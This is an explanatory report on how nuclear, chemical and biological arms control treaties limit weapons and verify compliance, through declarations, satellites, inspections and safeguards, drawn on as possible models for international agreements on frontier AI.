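# Nuclear, chemical and biological arms control as models for agreements on frontier AI

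## What do the three kinds of treaty limit, and who checks compliance?

In arms control, states agree to restrict weapons that they could otherwise build, keep or use. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes treaties that cap the number of weapons a state may have, ban a weapon but not the underlying science, try to keep a technology from spreading, or regulate only what armies do in war. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons include examples of all four. They also differ in who checks compliance. Two nuclear rivals watched each other, an international body inspects chemical plants around the world, and nobody inspects for biological weapons.

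Researchers have studied this record for lessons on governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements, covering what powers each created, who governed it and what happened when a state broke the rules. It makes sense to borrow from these treaties only if we are clear about whom they bind and what they restrict, and both are easy to get wrong.

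### The treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It followed the failure of a ban from before the First World War, in which European powers outlawed poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre note was technically allowable. The Protocol closed that loophole but left a larger one by allowing states to make and store gas. The United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union also declared, before ratifying, that the agreement would cease to be binding if any one country failed to comply. In effect, they promised only not to use these weapons first, which gave them a reason to keep a stockpile for retaliation.

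The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties may not develop, make, store or obtain biological agents or toxins unless the kind and amount are justified for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. They must also destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that the text does not itself ban the use of biological weapons but reaffirms the Geneva Protocol, which does. The convention did not create an inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation.

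The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993, two decades after the BWC, and entered into force in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges any party that has them to destroy them. Unlike the BWC, it has a body to check compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit civilian industry as well as military sites.

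In their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated how many nuclear weapons each could have, because neither side was willing to give them up. The treaties they negotiated in the 1970s were SALT I and SALT II, which covered long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which covered defences against them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) then cut the number of long-range nuclear weapons and of the vehicles that deliver them. START I entered into force in 1994 and New START, the last of the series, in 2011. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START lapsed in February 2026.

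The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was created to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which a treaty between two rivals does not address. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five parties (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) are recognized as nuclear-weapon states and have committed to pursue disarmament. All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for and inspects their civilian nuclear material under a system known as safeguards.

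### Parties, holders and capable actors

Although 193 states have agreed to ban chemical weapons, they were not all chemical powers, so parties, holders and capable actors must be counted separately. A *party* is a state that the treaty legally binds, whether or not it could build the weapon. A *holder* is an actor that has the weapon (or, for AI, the trained model). A *capable actor* is one that could build the weapon or system within a short time if it chose to.

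Only eight of the CWC's 193 parties ever declared a stockpile. IDSA (2021), an Indian defence research institute, lists them as Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. It puts the Russian and American share at 95% of the declared total, so those two states had to do nearly all the destruction. The other 185 parties also promised to destroy any chemical weapons they had, but declared none. The United States was the last to finish, destroying its final declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in total since 1997.

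After that day there ought to have been no declared holders left, but Syria, a party to the treaty and one of the eight declared possessors, still held chemical weapons that it had not reported. UN Geneva (2026) reported in June 2026 that inspectors there had found undeclared chemical munitions left from the government of Bashar al-Assad, whose declaration the OPCW had been unable to confirm since 2014. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). There may also be holders outside the treaty. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed the CWC, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. A specialist told Chemistry World that at least two of these four states may have sizeable stockpiles.

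Capable actors are the hardest to count, because capability leaves no single record. The best available proxy is what parties report about their chemical industries. The CWC sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with progressively larger civilian markets. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

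- 90 parties reported some relevant chemical activity for 2024.
- 37 expected activity during 2026 at plants that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals.
- 24 reported planned work for 2026 at facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which the convention permits in small amounts for purposes such as research and protection.

The true figure is probably several dozen states, well above the eight that declared stockpiles and well below the 193 that joined. Ninety is too high because it includes Panama, which reported only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals. Twenty-four is too low because it leaves out Germany and Russia, and Russia once had one of the two largest arsenals in the world.

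The number of treaty parties also differs from the number of weapon holders in the nuclear case. The United Nations counts 191 parties to the NPT, while nine states hold nuclear weapons. Those nine had an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figure cited in The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026). Five of the nine are the treaty's recognised nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, although the total of 191 still includes it. The BWC bars all its parties from holding biological weapons, yet the Soviet Union secretly developed them while it was a party, and the outside world learned of the programme from defectors.

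### How one state learns what another is doing

Treaty limits are difficult to design and check when a technology is *dual use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the German army used it as a weapon at Ypres. An inspector who finds a tank of chlorine at a waterworks therefore learns very little about anyone's intentions. Biological agents pose the same problem, so the BWC's central article sets limits based on purpose and quantity rather than simply listing forbidden germs. Vaccine makers need live pathogens, and banning those pathogens outright would prevent them from making vaccines.

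*Verification* means collecting evidence on whether parties are keeping a treaty, and then judging whether they are. In a January 2023 report to Congress, the US State Department cited evidence that Russia had refused to reschedule New START inspections after a pause for COVID-19, and that the treaty's joint commission had not met since October 2021. It judged that Russia was in non-compliance. The finding concerned access, and both governments kept saying that they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections it was harder for each to confirm that the other did.

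Under treaties with many parties, one body often collects evidence about compliance and another acts on it. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions.

States have several sources of evidence, and they differ mainly in how much cooperation each needs from the state under scrutiny.

*National technical means* require the least access to the monitored state. They are the satellites and sensors a state uses to monitor another without entering it. The standard example is a satellite that photographs missile silos. Lamberth and Scharre point out that SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on the parties' own intelligence collection, without on-site inspectors. Under START I, too, the two sides monitored each other mainly by satellite, and they agreed not to interfere with each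 other's monitoring. The method suits large objects that stand in the open for years, but it would not reveal what is in a fermentation tank.

A *declaration* is a party's formal report of its relevant facilities, materials or activities. Each CWC party must submit one to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the calendar year, covering the scheduled chemicals it dealt with and the plants involved. A party with nothing to report can file a nil declaration, as the Maldives did for 2025. Some parties report late: 72 met the deadline of 31 March 2026, whereas 101 had eventually reported for the year before. A declaration is also only the state's own account, as the Syrian case shows.

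In an *on-site inspection*, foreign or international inspectors visit a place to check a declaration or a suspicion. OPCW inspectors, for example, go to a chemical plant and compare what they find with what the government declared, and OPCW-approved laboratories can analyse samples elsewhere. The CWC also allows a challenge inspection, in which a party that suspects another can request a short-notice visit to any site. Inspections under START I were similar, but the inspectors came from the rival state, with American and Russian officers visiting each other's missile bases.

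In 1986 the BWC's parties agreed to exchange *confidence-building measures*, which are information that states share to reduce suspicion. The forms are due by 15 April each year. According to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, they cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, among other things. The forms resemble declarations, but no inspectors check them, so a false one could go undetected.

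### The regimes side by side

The CWC has 193 parties, according to the OPCW. Sources differ slightly on the BWC. UNODA counts 189 parties, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 after two states joined in 2025. UNODA's figure is safer because its toolkit names all eight states that are not parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Adding these eight to the 189 parties makes 197 states, the same total as the CWC's 193 parties and four non-parties.

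| Regime | Parties, late 2026 | What it limits or bans | Who verifies | Inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Two, until New START lapsed in February 2026 | Numbers of long-range nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles | Each side checks the other, with satellites, data exchange and (from START I on) inspectors | Not now; Russia halted them in 2022 |
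| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 191 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | IAEA | Yes, of civilian nuclear material |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 189 | All development, production and possession of biological and toxin weapons | No organisation; parties can consult each other or complain to the Security Council | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | All development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons | OPCW | Yes, of military and industrial sites |

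Two entries in the last column may change. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026) reports that OPCW members had failed to pay about 20 million euros by late November 2026, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, and that the director-general asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. The BWC, by contrast, could slowly gain verification. In August its parties were still negotiating over what future talks on verification might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) mentions that individual delegates have murmured about moving the work to a different forum, and its writer, Richard Guthrie, proposes the Geneva Protocol as the obvious candidate.

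As the table shows, the BWC and the CWC have almost the same number of parties, but only the CWC has inspectors, so the size of the membership cannot explain the difference. The CWC got its inspectorate even though dozens of states could make chemical weapons, so inspections don't require a small number of capable countries either. A small number may still help. Lamberth and Scharre argue that an agreement is more feasible the fewer countries it needs, and that Cold War arms control was easier because only two superpowers had to agree.

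Perhaps the technology matters more than the number of capable actors. A missile silo is hard to hide, whereas UNODA describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal. The explanation may instead be political. Lamberth and Scharre think that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which would explain why chemical weapons were banned and nuclear ones kept, regardless of what inspectors could see. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposal to verify the BWC out of concern for proprietary information. Anyone who wants to copy one of these treaties for frontier AI needs to know whether its results were due to the number of capable actors, the nature of the technology or politics.

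## How did the United States and the Soviet Union verify limits on nuclear missiles?

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union would let in very few American inspectors. By 2011 American and Russian officers were counting the warheads on each other's missiles. The two governments expanded inspections in stages, and they generally limited only what they had some way to check.

### Three inspections or seven

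The first big dispute over inspection was about nuclear tests. Both governments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, because the wind carries radioactive debris across borders. An explosion deep in rock may leave only a tremor, and seismologists at the time could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In the talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven, down from about twenty earlier.

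The two sides were only four visits a year apart when they failed to reach an agreement, but they also disagreed about what the visits were for. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected that inspection was a cover for espionage, and he offered three visits as a political concession to help President Kennedy win over the Senate. American officials wanted enough visits that a cheater would expect to be caught. The two sides also hadn't settled how large an area inspectors could search, so a compromise on five visits might well have broken down over the details.

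In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could monitor those three environments from outside the other's territory. Both superpowers continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

### Satellites and silos

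The United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, but no agreement followed. By the end of the decade, both countries had satellites that could photograph missile bases. SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, both signed in May 1972, depended on these satellites for verification.

SALT I froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine launch tubes) for five years but did not cap the missiles themselves. Silos are easier to count than missiles because they take months to build and cannot be moved, while a missile can be hidden in a building. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that a country facing a good missile defence would build more missiles to overwhelm it.

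In both treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (its satellites and sensors) or deliberately conceal things from them. A government that put a roof over its silos to hide them would break the treaty, even if it had built no extra missiles.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and this was the system's worst gap. SALT I did not limit warheads, and during the 1970s both countries fitted their missiles with several each, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. SALT II, which never entered into force, included a counting rule meant to fix this. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

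Satellites caught one important violation. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. Despite clear photographs, the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. It did not admit the violation until 1989, six years after the radar was detected, and later dismantled the installation.

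### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is in one respect easier to check than a cap, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. But many of these missiles were carried on trucks that could be hidden in a forest or a garage, so satellites alone were not enough to verify the ban.

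Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. In baseline inspections, officers from the other side then visited the listed sites and compared what they found with the list. They also watched the owner burn, crush or blow up the missiles. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 in total by 1991. Inspectors could later return at short notice to check that a former base had not gone back into use.

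The treaty allowed the United States to station inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union to station inspectors outside a plant in Magna, Utah, for up to 13 years. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, so inspectors at the gate could examine any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20. At other sites, inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell the missiles apart, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

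During the negotiations, the United States called for inspections anywhere and at any time. It backed away from that demand once the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept intrusive visits, partly because Soviet officers would have had the same right to enter American defence plants, where the United States evidently had its own secrets to protect.

### From attributed warheads to counted ones

START I limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. The treaty counted warheads by attributing a fixed number to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried.

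The rules had to stop a country from testing a powerful missile with one warhead and later loading it with many. The treaty text, reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, sets a minimum number of warheads that each missile of certain new types counts as carrying. This minimum is 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can send towards a target) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. If the throw-weight were 4,000 kilograms and the lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 250 kilograms, the result would be 6.4, so every missile of that type would count as carrying at least six warheads.

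Under START, inspectors could confirm the number and type of declared items at a site and that no other such items were there, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*. The second right matters because a declaration can describe every listed item accurately and still omit others.

The treaty was weaker on what happened to the warheads. A side had to remove the re-entry vehicles before eliminating a missile, but the legal analysis *START I* explains that nothing in the treaty restricted what it did with them afterwards. It could store them for another missile.

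A 2002 treaty was a step backwards. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Threat Assessment Brief* gives the treaty's limit as 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads, a term the treaty did not define, and lists no verification provisions.

New START restored inspections and changed what they measured. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives the main limits as 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead total now included the actual number on each deployed missile. Bombers were still assigned a number, set at one warhead each, although a bomber can carry many more.

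The parties exchanged data regularly and notified each other when it changed. Each missile, mobile missile launcher and bomber had its own identifying number, so inspectors could match what they saw to an entry in the database. The data included the location of each deployed delivery vehicle and the number of warheads on it, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as a first for an arms control treaty.

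Critics thought the new system was a bad deal. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* dismissed it as "Potemkin Village Verification". The paper listed twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START and argued that only two of that treaty's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. Short-notice inspections also fell from 28 a year to 18.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that each inspection did more under New START than under START. START inspectors could verify only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type, whereas New START inspectors verified the actual number. Ten of the 18 annual inspections, called Type One, took place at bases with deployed weapons and combined two inspections that START had kept separate. The other eight, called Type Two, took place at sites with only non-deployed weapons. Counting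 each Type One inspection as two, the Union of Concerned Scientists considered the 18 inspections equivalent to START's 28.

That seems a fair answer for deployed warheads. It is less convincing for production, because New START dropped the permanent monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant and relied on Russia to announce new missiles as they left.

### One inspection, from notice to count

To inspect a Russian base for land-based missiles, the United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying which base it would visit. Up to ten inspectors then flew to an agreed airport. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each party listed the types of plane it intended to use, and the other had ten days to object.

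After landing, the leader of the inspection team named the base it would inspect. Russia then had to stop moving the relevant missiles and launchers out of that base, and Russian escorts took the team there. At the opening briefing, the hosts gave the number of deployed missiles at the base and the number of warheads on each one. The inspectors chose a missile to look at only after receiving these numbers.

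The Russian crew opened the front of that missile out of the inspectors' sight and put covers over the re-entry vehicles, whose exact shape was secret. The inspectors then counted the covered objects. An American negotiating draft from September 2009, contained in WikiLeaks' *cable 09STATE95978*, proposed letting inspectors measure the covers beforehand and then look for no more than 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

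Both sides signed a report at the end of an inspection. Pentagon slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the same sequence for an inspection in the United States, with Russian officers arriving, naming a site and inspecting a Minuteman III missile. The slides describe inspection reports as "factual accounts" of what happened on site. It was up to the two governments to decide whether the facts amounted to a violation.

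Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the method worked because the hosts had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. If a tenth of all missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have a 65% chance of exposing at least one of them (1 − 0.9^10), and thirty picks a 96% chance. A government might hide one or two extra warheads, but it would struggle to hide enough to matter militarily.

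However, a correct count did not guarantee that the missiles would carry the same number of warheads a month later. Inspectors could not see the warheads in storage, which either side could have loaded onto its missiles after the inspectors left. They also could not look under the warheads' covers, so they learned nothing about the design.

New START also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, called this the treaty's fundamental flaw. He said the treaty covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. He also complained that it did not constrain Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile or its Poseidon torpedo.

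### Why it helped to have only two parties

Because there were only two parties, each country was subject to the inspection procedures it had negotiated. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a US military office at Travis Air Force Base in California helped keep an inventory of Russian weapons and assisted the Russians who came to inventory US weapons. US escorts who obstructed a Russian team could expect their own colleagues to get the same treatment in Russia. The agency's director, Kenneth Myers, told the Senate that it was responsible for inspection, escort and monitoring, so neither country needed an international secretariat to do the work.

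SALT, INF, START and New START each had a private commission, made up of the two governments, to handle disputes. The commission could not rule against either government, but it could settle technical questions, such as how many warheads to attribute to a missile of a fundamentally new design, without amending the treaty. It also allowed a government to correct a mistake without a public confrontation.

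Each party's main protection was that if the other built forbidden missiles, it could do the same. Both the United States and Russia knew this. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that whether a violator gains depends on the consequences once the violation is detected. Those consequences were fairly easy to foresee between two rivals with comparable arsenals.

Because there were only two parties, they could also fit the limits to their own forces. SALT I let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. New START let each side choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers under the shared ceiling. When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet long-range weapons on their territory. They joined START I but gave up the weapons, and later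 limits applied only to the United States and Russia.

### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty was the first to collapse. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed what it said were parts of the missile near Moscow. American officials answered that the display did not show how far the missile could fly. Russia made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

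Inspectors could not settle whether Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. Outsiders had to weigh American intelligence, much of it unpublished, against Russian denials. NATO governments sided with the United States, which left the treaty in August 2019.

China was also part of the problem, because it had never joined the treaty and had built large numbers of the missiles that the United States and Russia had agreed to give up. President Trump mentioned both China and Russia when he announced in 2018 that he intended to withdraw. In his 2026 speech, DiNanno gave only Russian violations as the reason for withdrawing, and said that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were close to deployment.

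New START broke down more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts that on-site inspections, interrupted by COVID-19 in 2020, never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from doing their job. The reciprocity that had opened the bases then helped to end what was left of the exchange. After Russia suspended the treaty, the United States retaliated in 2023 by withholding data and notifications and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas.

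The two governments disagree about who was to blame for the suspension. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) calls it an inevitable response to the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy". The ministry objects in particular to American missile defences, which it says broke the treaty's link between offensive and defensive weapons, and accuses the United States of a material breach.

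In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for at least a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it never received a formal answer. Trump had called the idea "good", according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). But he let the treaty lapse on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that he called for a new one.

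DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty could not legally be extended a second time. That is true but doesn't answer Putin's offer of a voluntary pledge. His more substantial argument was that the limits no longer suited a world with three large nuclear powers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said much the same the day before the treaty expired. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it's impossible to do something that doesn't include China".

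Both governments still acknowledge that the treaty had some value. In its statement, Russia credited it with discouraging an arms race and making large cuts possible, and DiNanno acknowledged that data exchanges and inspections had contributed to "some level of verification". Both sides complain mainly about what the treaty left out and how the other behaved.

China has its own reasons for staying away. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times, and DiNanno expects more than 1,000 by 2030. That is still far below the American and Russian totals. Beijing has long held that the two larger powers have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. An equal ceiling for all three would either leave China room to build up or require the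 other two to make very deep cuts. SALT I could trade one side's advantage in missiles against the other's in bombers, but it's hard to see what similar trade could be made with China.

### What remained in December 2026

No treaty has replaced New START, and American and Russian long-range nuclear forces are under no binding limits. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start negotiations quickly. Later that month, American officials met the Russians and then the Chinese in Geneva. China's ambassador ruled out three-way negotiations, Fakti.bg reports. Russia wanted any more ambitious deal to take account of the British and French arsenals.

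The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the full text they agreed on. Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it sets no limits and provides for no inspections.

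The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a sign of movement, but an omission is weak evidence. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that as he understood it China's position had not changed, and that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or with both Washington and Beijing (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

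The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) harshly criticizes the summit. It points out that these three states have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

The United States and Russia still have an older agreement to notify each other before certain missile launches, and both run round-the-clock centres for passing on such messages. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests bringing China into both arrangements. It also describes a more ambitious option, in which all three countries would voluntarily promise to stay under New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so the promise would barely constrain Beijing. But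 no country would have the right to inspect the others' forces, and the council warns that such an agreement could become unstable without formal verification.

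## How were nuclear weapons kept to a few states?

The missile treaties needed only two signatures because few other states had nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, but American leaders in the early 1960s doubted that the number would stay so low. In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless talks on a test ban succeeded, the four nuclear powers of the day might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963).

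### How far off were the forecasts?

Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states was well above what his own officials expected, so the gap between 25 and today's nine overstates the effect of policy. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces his warning to a secret memo that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had written a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. That would have made twelve, although he added that many more could follow as costs fell.

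China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel probably had one by 1973. India exploded a device in 1974. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. The other four countries on McNamara's list never built any, while Pakistan and North Korea, which he did not list, eventually did. Kennedy had also been too pessimistic earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964, but only five did.

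Part of the trouble was that it is easy to assume that states able to build nuclear weapons will do so. American intelligence agencies tried to distinguish ability from intent. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), they judged that Canada could test a device one to two years after deciding to, Sweden in three to four, West Germany in four to five, and Italy, India and Japan in five to six. But they thought that, apart from the United States and Britain, only France and possibly Israel among non-communist states had decided to build nuclear weapons. By 1966, as Lavoy recounts, the agencies expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years.

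So policy probably did not stop sixteen countries on the verge of building a bomb. A 1985 American assessment that Lavoy describes gave two reasons why countries like Sweden, West Germany and Japan, which could have built one, kept choosing not to. The incentives to build nuclear weapons had turned out weaker than analysts once thought, and the disadvantages had grown, partly because the superpowers worked together against proliferation.

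### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and weapon designers generally want around 90%. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier. Enrichment plants repeatedly exploit that small difference in weight to separate the two. In 1961 the leading method was to pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which required enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity.

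Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must dissolve it by remote control in a heavily shielded reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. A country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium in weapons.

In their 1961 estimate, the intelligence agencies noted that almost everything else was getting easier to obtain, including uranium, reactors, trained technicians and information about weapon design. They expected most of the time between a decision and a first bomb to go on building and running the plants that produce fissile material. Even a minimal programme would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This bottleneck made control practical, because exporters had something to withhold and inspectors knew which plants mattered most. (Some proposals for AI treaties treat advanced chips as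 a similar bottleneck.)

The agencies also warned that fissile material could become easier to make if engineers perfected the gas centrifuge, which would use less electricity, work on a small scale and be easier to hide. Engineers did perfect it, and Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built centrifuge plants. The difficulty of making fissile material therefore explains the slow early spread of nuclear weapons better than it explains why only nine states have them now.

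### The bargain and the audit

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India's 1974 test did not qualify it. The five recognized states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

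Safeguards work like a bank audit. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check those accounts by counting, weighing and sampling the material. They take the opening stock, add what came in, then subtract what went out and what is still there. The remainder, called "material unaccounted for", should be close to zero. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves.

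The IAEA measures possible losses in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size early enough for other governments to react.

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a research reactor with a few dozen fuel rods, but much harder at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could be missing without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts. Seals and cameras partly make up for this imprecision, but they cover only the places where inspectors have installed them.

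### Suppliers and allies

India's 1974 test exposed a different weakness, because its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year the main exporters, including both superpowers, set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) describes a loophole that suppliers also had to close. A state outside the NPT could buy nuclear material by accepting safeguards only on the plant that used it, whereas members had to accept them on everything. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union, which together dominated the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding the same full safeguards from non-members.

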